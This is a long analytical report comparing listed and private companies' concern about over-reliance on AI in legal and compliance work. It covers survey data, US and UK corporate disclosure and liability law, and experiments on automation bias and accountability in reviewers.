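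Listed companies are usually larger than private ones. White & Case published results by both listing status and revenue for many of its other questions.

| The respondent's organisation | Listed | Private | Highest revenue | Lowest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for both compliance and investigations | 44% | 23% | 59% | 14% |
| Has a policy on employees' use of AI | 75% | 44% | 79% | 34% |
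| Includes AI in company-wide risk management | 71% | 44% | 79% | 30% |
| Has a policy on messaging apps outside its network | 72% | 50% | 79% | 54% |
| Bans disappearing messages | 58% | 33% | 67% | 39% |
| Has considered reporting possible misconduct to the US Justice Department | 57% | 37% | 56% | 33% |
| Weighs internal investigations of staff and third parties in pay and awards | 51% | 29% | 64% | 27% |
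| Names over-reliance on AI as a concern | 55% | 35% | not published | not published |

Listed and private organisations differ by 20 to 31 points in the first seven rows, so the 20-point gap in concern about over-reliance is not unusual. The gap is at least as large on whether they ban disappearing messages and whether an internal investigation affects pay and awards. Neither has much to do with AI, so the cause may be something general about listed companies. That could equally be governance pressure or size. In all seven rows, the highest-revenue and lowest-revenue respondents differ even more than listed and private ones. This comparison somewhat favours size as the explanation, because it leaves out the middle of the revenue scale.

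Company size alone could produce the whole gap, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 70 percent of the listed companies and 20 percent of the private ones were large, and that 67 percent of respondents in large companies and 27 percent in small ones worried about over-reliance, whether or not the company was listed. Concern would then be 0.7 × 67 + 0.3 × 27 = 55 percent among listed companies and 0.2 × 67 + 0.8 × 27 = 35 percent among private ones. The survey has no figures to confirm or rule out this split, but a 40-point difference between large and small companies would be consistent with the revenue columns above.

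Large companies have plausible reasons to worry more. A general counsel with 300 staff in twelve countries cannot know how each of them uses AI, while the only lawyer at a small company knows who checked a summary. Large departments also have specialists who follow the debate about AI risks and are familiar with the term "over-reliance".

Heavier use of AI is a weaker explanation. Listed companies were only 21 percentage points more likely to use AI for both compliance and investigations. That difference could produce the full gap in concern only if 13 percent of respondents without such use were concerned and 108 percent of those with it, which is impossible. AI use could still explain part of the gap, or all of it if the true gap is close to 8 points. The published breakdown by listing status also omits the 26 percent of respondents whose organisations used AI only for compliance, and does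 not show how many documents anyone processed with AI.

A policy on AI could raise concern by teaching people what to worry about. An employee who has just taken a course on the dangers of unchecked output is more likely to recognise over-reliance as an answer option. By the same calculation, policies would produce the whole gap if 71 percent of respondents with a policy and 7 percent of those without one named over-reliance, a split that is possible but extreme. Concern could also lead to policies, since a company that is already worried has a reason to write one.

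Listing may raise concern partly through AI policies. Suppose a stock exchange listing leads a board to demand an AI policy, and the policy makes staff more concerned. A researcher who compared only companies with policies would then find little difference between listed and private ones, and might wrongly conclude that listing had no effect. Company size raises this problem less, since most companies are large before they list.

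Private equity firms, which buy and run companies with investors' money, may lower the figure for private organisations. They made up about 9 percent of respondents, or 24 people. Only 10 percent of them used AI for both compliance and investigations, compared with 43 percent of ordinary companies, and 30 percent had a policy on AI use, compared with 68 percent. If all 24 counted as private and none named over-reliance, 37 of the other 82 private respondents did, or 45 percent. Even then, a gap of 10 points with listed companies would remain.

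White & Case could use its data to compare listed and private companies of similar size, but its survey is too small to give a clear answer. About 77 respondents (29 percent) worked for companies with revenue between $1.1 billion and $10 billion. If 46 of them worked for listed companies and 31 for private ones, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups would be about 22 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap itself.

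Greater concern at listed companies also does not mean that they check less. Of the respondents whose organisations included AI in company-wide risk management, 79 percent said they had controls to make sure AI was reliable and staff used it lawfully. If that rate was the same in both groups, about 56 percent of listed companies and 35 percent of private organisations had these controls as well as including AI in company-wide risk management. These figures almost match the figures for concern. Listed companies may therefore have more controls as well as more concern, though a formal control does not necessarily catch errors.

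### Other surveys that separate listed companies

No other large survey seems to have covered over-reliance specifically and reported separate results for listed companies. The closest is *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* (Beasley, Branson and Pagach, 2026), an autumn 2025 survey of 1,735 executives on how important generative AI was among their organisation's risks. Of the 361 respondents from listed companies, 54 percent called it a top risk, compared with 46 percent of the full sample. Without the listed companies, the full-sample figure falls to about 44 percent, so the gap is about 10 points, half as large as in the White & Case survey. The comparison group is also more mixed, since it includes charities, universities and government agencies.

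The gap disappears among the most worried executives. AI was one of the ten biggest risks for 22 percent of listed companies and 23 percent of the full sample. The only difference was just below the top ten, where 32 percent of listed companies placed AI, compared with 23 percent of the full sample. Listed companies may just keep longer lists of risks. For example, a listed manufacturer with a risk committee might track sixty risks and rank AI fourteenth, while a family firm with the same worries might rank only its top five.

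Beasley and colleagues also found that 69 percent of the 453 organisations where AI was already changing the business substantially called it a top risk. Among the others, the figure works out at about 38 percent. Listed companies were more often in the first group (37 percent, compared with about 23 percent of other organisations). Multiplying this 14-point difference in use by the 31-point difference in concern gives a little over 4 points. If AI use itself raises concern, heavier use might therefore account for about 4 points of the 10-point gap in concern between listed companies and the rest.

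Concern varied by a similar amount with size and industry. AI was a top risk for 56 percent of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue and 42 percent of those with less than $10 million. The figure was 54 percent in finance, insurance and real estate, the same as for listed companies, and 30 percent in construction. If many of the listed companies were banks, listed companies could therefore report more concern even if being listed made no difference.

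KPMG's *private company CEO Outlook* (2026) partly controls for size by comparing chief executives of 305 listed and 95 private US companies, all with annual revenue above $500 million. In August and September 2025, 53 percent of those at listed companies said the cost of introducing AI was a challenge, compared with 34 percent at private ones. Fewer said the same of the time it takes, at 35 and 23 percent respectively. Listed and private companies can therefore differ considerably even when all are large, although neither question concerns over-reliance.

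People at listed companies don't simply worry more about everything. Private companies' chief executives were much more likely to name cybersecurity as a pressure on their short-term decisions (43 percent, compared with 24 percent at listed companies). Almost equal shares named regulatory pressure, 23 percent at listed companies and 22 percent at private ones. The difference would probably be larger if listed companies felt much more regulatory pressure than private companies of similar size. But KPMG asked about regulation in general, and chief executives may notice it less than the lawyers and compliance staff who deal with it.

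Companies' concern about AI also differs from what they require of their directors. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) describes a survey from March and April 2026, mostly of company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Among listed companies, 8 percent expected directors who used AI for board work to have a person review its output, check its sources or verify its accuracy, compared with 18 percent of private companies. Only 11 private companies answered, so the 18 percent represents two companies, and if one of them had answered differently, the two groups would have looked about the same. The figure for listed companies is more informative because it comes from 72 answers, and it shows that few companies have told their directors to check AI output, even where concern about AI is high.

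Listed companies can look well prepared or careless depending on how a survey words its questions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* reports a poll by the software company Diligent in which 22 percent of directors of listed companies said their board had adopted formal policies on AI governance or oversight. In the White & Case survey, 75 percent of respondents from listed companies had a policy on AI use. Both figures can be true, because a legal department can forbid staff to upload contracts to public chatbots even if the board hasn't adopted a policy on how it oversees AI.

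### How an unread ruling could affect a listed company

Listed companies have legal duties that could explain the extra concern, though the surveys cannot show whether they do. Suppose the pump maker is listed in New York and a customer is suing it over a burst pump. The legal department uses AI to summarise pending lawsuits for the finance team. The court has just rejected the company's main defence, but the summary describes the case as "awaiting a ruling", and nobody opens the court file. US accounting rules require the company to record a probable loss that it can reasonably estimate, which here is $12 million. The finance team records nothing, and the company reports a pre-tax profit of $150 million instead of $138 million.

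The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting fraud, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its periodic reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the procedures for bringing important information to them. If they did not know about the ruling, the first statement was honest. But the procedures they vouched for had failed, because the lost defence went unnoticed.

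The act also requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. Because the finance team depends on the litigation summary, a lawyer's review of the summary can become one of these controls, and the auditor may ask what the lawyer compared it with. If the lawyer didn't compare it with anything, the company may have to disclose a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that its controls will miss a material error. A company can have a material weakness even if this year's accounts are correct.

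If the company has to correct its accounts, its executives may lose money too. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover incentive pay that executives received because of misstated figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong. If a reported profit of $150 million is corrected to $138 million, an executive whose bonus was tied to profit must repay whatever the lower figure would not have earned. Even executives who have never used the AI tool therefore have a personal stake in whether someone reads the court file.

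Few AI errors are big enough to trigger these duties. Auditors often start with a materiality threshold of about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which is $7.5 million here. Smaller errors can also be material, for example if they turn a loss into a profit. But an ordinary mistake in a supplier summary, which might cost the company $4,000 or $13,000, would fall far below that threshold. In the checking rule, listing greatly raises the penalty F for a few serious errors and hardly changes it for the rest.

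### Warnings to investors and lawsuits after a price fall

A listed company's annual report also has to describe important lawsuits, so an error in the litigation summary could end up in it. Most S&P 500 companies now list AI as a material risk in the same report. *How Do Public Companies Manage and Disclose AI Risk?* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, argues that a main danger for listed companies is adopting AI without matching investment in governance. Adding a warning to the report costs much less than that investment, so the warnings don't show how many companies check AI output well.

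A warning can mislead if it presents a known problem as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a statement that someone could misuse its users' data, because they alleged that the company already knew of such misuse. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Suppose the pump maker's lawyers found a dozen false litigation summaries in the spring. If the company states in its next annual report only that AI "could" produce errors, shareholders might make a similar argument.

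Suppose the company announces the $12 million loss and its share price falls by $2. Investors who bought shares at the higher price may sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. They have to show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it acted with intent or (in most courts) serious recklessness, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. If they bought 30 million shares in the relevant period and still hold them, the $2 fall would support claims of up to $60 million, five times the loss the summary left out. Some of the fall might not count, since other news may have moved the price that day.

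These suits depend heavily on a public market. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors relied on a false statement if it affected the market price at which they bought. Thousands of shareholders can therefore sue together without each proving that they read the company's report. Investors in a private company can also sue for fraud, but they usually have to show that they relied on what the company told them, and they cannot point to a sudden fall in a market price.

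The requirement of intent or recklessness protects a company from liability for many honest mistakes involving AI. A lawyer who forgot to open one court file was probably careless, which does not meet that standard. Recklessness would be easier to prove if someone had warned the chief financial officer months earlier that nobody was checking the summaries. But when a company sells new shares to the public, buyers in the offering can generally hold it liable for a material misstatement in the offering documents without proving intent.

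In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers false and misleading statements. Investors must identify a statement that the missing information makes misleading. A company that says nothing about how it checks AI output therefore runs less risk under that rule than one that claims to do checks that it doesn't do.

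### False claims about AI

Such boasts can bring action from regulators as well as investors. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, settled a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq. Presto had claimed that its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders still required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition.

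Presto hid the human work behind its AI, but a legal department is more likely to claim human work that doesn't happen. Suppose the pump maker's yearly report states that "qualified lawyers review all AI-generated legal summaries", but the department's records show that one lawyer approved 60 of them in eleven minutes. Whoever wrote the sentence may have done so in good faith, having seen an approval recorded for every summary. If investors would consider the point important, the company has a misleading statement in its report, and its own records are evidence of this. A listed company may therefore face more legal risk from nominal review of every summary than from openly admitting that it checks only a sample.

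Private companies can face action over false AI claims too. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases. According to the charges, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. The Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, a private company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Listed companies make more public statements, and more investors can rely on them, but the ban on deceiving investors and customers also applies to private companies.

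### The new declaration in Britain

A new British requirement bears more directly on checking. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a board declares in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date. It also describes any that were not and what the company has done about them. The provision covers financial years that began on or after January 1, 2026. A company whose financial year matches the calendar year will make its first declaration in the report it publishes in 2027, about its controls as of December 31, 2026.

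These controls cover operations and compliance as well as finance, and each board decides which are material. If the pump maker were listed in London and bought most of its castings from countries under partial sanctions, its board might well treat supplier screening as material. The board would then need evidence that reviewers catch errors. A log showing that a supervisor approved every summary would be weak evidence, and if reviewers had caught only 20 percent of planted errors in a recheck, the board would find it hard to call the control effective.

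The code leaves boards considerable freedom. Companies may depart from it if they explain why, and they don't have to hire an auditor to examine the declaration. A board could also decide that no control involving AI is material. The declaration may lead some companies to test their reviews properly and others to collect more signatures. Nobody can yet tell which response will be more common, because most companies have not made their first declaration.

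Provision 29 also cannot explain much of the gap in the White & Case survey. Only 6 percent of respondents, about 16 people, worked for organisations headquartered in Britain, and they answered before the provision took effect. They could have been preparing for it, but most listed companies in the survey were probably subject to other countries' rules.

### Duties that private companies share

Many of the most serious duties in this field apply to private and listed companies alike. US sanctions law applies to the pump maker whether or not its shares are listed, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties even if the company did not know that it was dealing with a sanctioned person. If an AI summary wrongly clears a sanctioned supplier, a private company may pay as much as a listed one. Whether the client is listed also makes no difference to judges who discover invented cases in a filing.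 The US Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes, which it extended in September 2024 to cover how companies manage AI risks, applies to both kinds of company.

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids both private and listed American companies to bribe foreign officials. Its requirements to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls apply only to companies that have securities registered in the US or must file reports with the SEC. Suppose the AI summary leaves out an article about the foundry's habit of paying customs officials, and the pump maker later reimburses such a payment as a "handling fee". If the pump maker is listed, the false entry can break the law even when the sum is too small to matter to investors. If it is private, it would face the bribery charge, if prosecutors could prove it, but not the accounting one.

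Enforcement of that act was unusually uncertain when White & Case's respondents answered. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations by the Justice Department, which issued narrower guidelines in June. The immediate chance of prosecution was therefore a weak reason for concern about bribery law, but companies plan several years ahead, and a later administration can prosecute older conduct within the legal time limit.

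Company directors have a duty of oversight under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. The duty goes back to the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings. In 2023 a Delaware court held that corporate officers have a duty of oversight too.

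A leading case on this duty, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), involved a private company. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although ice cream was the company's only business. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue. Directors of a private pump maker could face a similar claim if they never asked how the company checks that its pumps are safe, whether people or AI do the checking.

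A single unread summary would almost never make directors liable under *Caremark*, which requires bad faith rather than carelessness. The risk of liability grows if a general counsel tells the board that reviewers miss most errors in safety reports and the directors do nothing. Directors of listed and private companies formally have the same duty of oversight, but listed companies have many more shareholders who might enforce it. If three siblings own all of a private company and also sit on its board, there may be nobody willing to sue.

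Private companies that sell bonds to the public in the US can help separate the effect of legal duties from that of a share price. Like listed companies, they often have to file yearly reports and certify their accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, but their shares have no market price. If their lawyers and compliance staff worry about over-reliance as much as those at listed companies of the same size and industry, the reporting duties are probably an important cause. If they worry no more than those at other private companies, the concern at listed companies is more likely to come from shareholders and publicity.

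## Whether accountability makes people check more

Listed companies answer to more outsiders than private ones, but this affects over-reliance only if it changes what a reviewer does with an AI summary. Psychologists define accountability as expecting to have to justify a decision to someone who may judge it. Accountability could lead to more checking, because a supervisor who must explain an approval in person has more reason to open the file. Studies of this idea since the 1990s have had mixed results.

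### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes in detail the simplified flight task used in the early experiments. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the 80 students had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any announcement at a glance.

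On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without an aid overlooked 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, added accountability to a task of this kind. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified the aid's advice more and made fewer errors of omission and commission. This is the best evidence that accountability increases checking, because the researchers assigned it. But the effect may depend on what people are accountable for. A supervisor who answers mainly for approving thirty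 files a week, rather than for getting them right, may check less as a result.

Two papers provide weaker support. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported on two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, described paired experiments with students and commercial pilots. Both found that people who felt accountable made fewer automation-related errors. However, researchers cannot assign people to feel accountable, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever they are told.

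In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. If the four groups were of equal size, each had only 13 students, so a few individuals could have changed the result. Both aids were also wrong far more often than a good summary tool, so a student who checked would soon find a mistake, whereas a reviewer may check dozens of supplier summaries before finding one.

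### Being told and feeling accountable

The experiment with airline pilots, however, found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. They flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or reported one wrongly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they used the automation, double-checked more and made fewer errors than the others. Airline pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so being accountable to a researcher may add little. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

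Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signals that had not been there. If reviewers' memories work the same way, a supervisor could sincerely certify that a comparison with the file took place when it had not.

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested an instruction much like those in company AI policies. They asked 93 people, 90 percent of them full-time students, to act as recruiters and choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two unqualified people and underrated one good candidate. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

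The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first received basic instructions. The second also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. The third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

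The warning about errors had some effect on how much people checked. In the first task, people who read it opened an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 in the basic group. In the second, they spent more time on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the transcripts could not reveal the dashboard's errors. The warned group rated their decisions more highly than the basic group did, but did not choose significantly better applicants. All the groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

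The notice about responsibility did not significantly change any measure of checking. People who read it opened 10.5 detailed profile pages in the first task. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from the basic group runs from about four fewer pages to eight more, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful effect. People who read the notice did agree more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. Staff asked whether a new company policy had made them more careful might likewise say yes even if their behaviour had not changed.

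Across all the groups, people who spent more time on the profiles and opened more of them made better choices. This doesn't prove that checking more improved their choices, since motivated people may both check more and choose better. But it suggests that checking was useful and that the notice failed because it didn't get people to check.

### Answering for the result or for the method

Outcome accountability means having to answer for how a decision turned out, and process accountability means having to answer for how it was made. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two in experiments where people judged other people's attitudes. Process accountability improved the judgements in some respects, while outcome accountability did not help. They likened outcome accountability to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit, which adds pressure but no guidance.

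Process accountability does not always help. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. This made them less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor the way they reached their judgements.

The largest experiment on the question supports outcome accountability, though it did not involve AI advice. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for their method or for both equally.

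Forecasters held accountable for their method received a monthly score. Half of it was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often, clicking on news stories and including links in explanations. The other half was based on forecasters' ratings of how useful the explanations were. Everyone had the same training and learned how the events turned out.

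The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The group's average forecast scored 0.277 under outcome accountability, 0.297 under both kinds of accountability together, and 0.330 under process accountability. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 63 percent chance would score 0.277, and one who always gave it 59 percent would score 0.330.

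The gap between outcome and process accountability grew over time. Forecasters with no accountability did much worse, at 0.411, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited them separately and did not train them. Process accountability's one clear advantage was that people's explanations did more to improve others' forecasts.

Chang and colleagues suggest that these results differ from earlier ones because the tasks differ. In most laboratory tasks, a known method reliably gives good answers, so it helps to hold people to that method. Political forecasting has no such method, so people have to learn by trial and error. Looking up a citation is closer to the laboratory tasks, because anyone who opens the right database will find out whether the case exists. Judging whether a foundry with a doubtful owner is too risky is more like forecasting.

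However, the forecasters learned the result of a question about three times a month, and legal reviewers rarely get such feedback. Suppose a supervisor approves 1,500 supplier summaries a year, 30 of which contain a serious error, and outsiders have a 5 percent chance of discovering each error that gets through. If the supervisor checks nothing, there is a 21 percent chance that no error is discovered that year. If the supervisor's checks catch 21 of the errors, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one of the other nine is discovered. A company that judged supervisors only by discovered errors would clear about a fifth of the careless ones and blame more than a third of the careful ones. The supervisors would also learn little about which checks work.

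### What fines, lawsuits and supervisors ask about

Most of the pressure on legal and compliance staff combines accountability for outcomes with accountability for process. Inquiries usually begin after a bad outcome and then examine the process that led to it.

| Source of pressure | What starts it | What matters then | Kind of accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court fine for citing an invented case | Someone cannot find the case | Whether the lawyer looked it up | Mainly process, after a bad outcome |
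| Civil penalty for breaking US sanctions law | A forbidden payment comes to light | The breach itself, though a good compliance programme can lower the penalty | Mainly outcome |
| Client's negligence lawsuit | The client loses money or a case | Whether the lawyer took reasonable care and whether carelessness caused the loss | Both |
| Supervisor's review | A routine or a random selection | Whatever the supervisor asks for, such as page references or a finished form | Mainly process |

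A fine or lawsuit arrives months or years after the approval, and often only the company pays. The analyst who accepted "closed without charges" in the summary may have left by then. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites an earlier review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that in most situations accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. A distant fine meets the first condition only if the reviewer thinks of it while reading the summary. A supervisor's review is harder to forget, but it may not meet the second condition, because staff usually know whether their supervisor prefers a careful objection or a quick approval.

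The supervisor's questions also affect what people check. An analyst who has to show the page behind every statement about a legal dispute will probably find that nothing supports "closed without charges", but one who only has to tick a box marked "reviewed" can do so without looking for any evidence. Neither procedure makes the analyst look for the bribery trial that the summary left out.

### When accountability increases reliance on an algorithm

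Lerner (2003) sets out a framework for when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) reports an experiment that suggests how accountability could make over-reliance on algorithms worse. It examined how managers use advice in operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, and reporting decisions, such as what value to state to outsiders. The researchers expected people to feel more accountable for reporting decisions because outsiders examine them.

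The participants were 410 online workers, not managers, who each earned $1 for about seven minutes' work. They imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report the value on a loan application. An algorithm or a human estate agent then gave an estimate 6 percent below theirs, and they gave a final figure. The researchers measured the weight people gave the advice as the fraction of the gap they moved towards it. Someone who first said $500,000, received advice of $470,000 and changed their estimate to $485,000 gave it a weight of 0.5.

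When people did not know how accurate the algorithm was, they relied on it more if they expected outside scrutiny. Those filling in a loan application gave its advice an average weight of 0.72, compared with 0.53 for those deciding whether to sell. In a follow-up experiment, people who aimed to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than people who aimed to be accurate. People may prefer an algorithm's figure because it looks impartial and is easier to defend.

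Some participants also learned that the advice was accurate 90 percent of the time. This raised the weight they gave the algorithm's advice from 0.53 to 0.65 in decisions about selling, but made almost no difference on loan applications (0.70). The same information raised the weight participants gave the human agent's advice on loan applications from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues' explanation is that accountable people pay closer attention to an algorithm's flaws and so are more critical of its known errors. Participants still relied heavily on the algorithm.

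This experiment measured reliance, not over-reliance, because the house had no true value to judge the answers against. Participants also could not check how the algorithm had reached its estimate, and the effect of scrutiny when no accuracy figure was given was not the researchers' main prediction. But a general counsel who has to defend a supplier's risk rating to an auditor could be similarly tempted to adopt the tool's rating over an analyst's, regardless of which is better. Accountability would then make people rely more on the tool to avoid blame, without reducing their effort.

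### Experts doing their own work

Students and online workers have little reason to care whether the advice they follow is right, so experiments with them may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of studies on AI help with data analysis, offers some support for this. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Of the nine, five used online workers with no stake in the task, and the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias.

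Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias could come from participants having no incentive to review the advice properly. Knowledge could explain the pattern equally well, because experts can spot errors without trying harder. There are only about a dozen studies, and they also differed in how often the AI was wrong and how hard the tasks were. A direct test would give the same experts the same task and vary only what they stood to lose. Beck and colleagues instead offered a small bonus to online workers.

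Large numbers of experts can still follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

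| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures do not show how often they would have been right without AI, so the bad advice may have done less harm than the drop suggests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. Other research in the same review found that junior trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice.

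This matters for legal departments, where a junior analyst often checks the summary against the file. The radiologists also had less at stake than in a clinic, since no patient's treatment depended on their answers. But higher stakes do not guarantee checking, as the court cases over invented citations show.

### Language models and professionals

Recent experiments with language models come mostly from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a leading language model significantly biased physicians' diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, gave physicians AI suggestions while they questioned a simulated patient and also found signs of over-reliance. But the same paper cites an earlier trial in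 which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own, so those physicians may have ignored good advice.

A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copied AI output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists had help from a chatbot that had assessed the patient before the consultation. A program trained to tell their notes from those of unaided doctors did little better than chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. Real responsibility for patients may have kept the doctors independent. However, the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have written anyway.

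None of these medical trials varied whether the professionals were accountable to anyone, so they do not show whether accountability changes how professionals respond to AI advice.

Auditors are closer to compliance staff, because they check a company's figures and answer to regulators for how they do it. In their case, the problem was under-reliance. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on how auditors use advice from specialists who work with AI. In one part, auditors wrote about either their weakest or their strongest skills, then assessed a discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a present value (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). The company's management had chosen an aggressive rate. The specialist always advised that it was too aggressive, but the researchers varied how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

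Auditors who felt that their skills were out of date tended to discount good advice when it was based on AI. This makes an auditor more likely to accept management's rate, so distrust of AI can weaken a check. As a remedy, the researchers tested a short self-affirmation exercise, in which people reflect on their strengths. More accountability would not obviously have helped, since the auditors' problem was not a lack of effort.

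### From the simulator to the legal department

Accountability probably works less well in legal work than it did in the student experiments. Checking took only a glance in Skitka's flight task, but finding an omission in the foundry's file can mean reading 140 pages. Accountability may make someone look at a gauge without making them read for an hour. The flight task also lasted little more than an hour, whereas a supervisor approves summaries every week for years. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and that in earlier experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure.

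Wilkins tried to study accountability without a supervisor in the room. In the experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Accountability may therefore affect behaviour even when no supervisor is present, though the experiment did not measure whether people check for errors.

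The experiments also compare people who have to answer for their work with people who do not. Lawyers and compliance staff at private companies already answer to managers, courts and, in many cases, professional bodies. A stock market listing only adds to that accountability. If going from no accountability to some has the largest effect, the difference in checking between listed and private companies could be small even if accountability works well. The pilots' results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

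Direct evidence on lawyers is still missing. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* recommends extending its survey of law students to practising advocates and court officers to find out whether professional experience reduces automation bias. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments with auditors. They predict that automating part of the work with generative AI will lower auditors' own motivation and, with it, the quality of their judgement. If they are right, a department could make its reviewers more accountable but still leave them less inclined to check closely, because they do less of the work themselves.

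## How governance pressure can reduce checking

Accountability led students in a flight simulator to check more, but inside a company it comes with deadlines, budgets and forms. Demands from boards, investors, regulators and courts might therefore increase over-reliance. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Pressure to adopt AI and cut costs gives each reviewer more output to check.
2. Companies judge reviewers on speed and records more than on the errors they catch.
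3. Following an approved tool is easier to defend than departing from it.
4. Reviewers therefore accept more of the tool's output, even where it is wrong.

If all four are true, a listed company could worry more about over-reliance than a private one, have more rules against it, and still have more of it.

### Pressure to adopt AI

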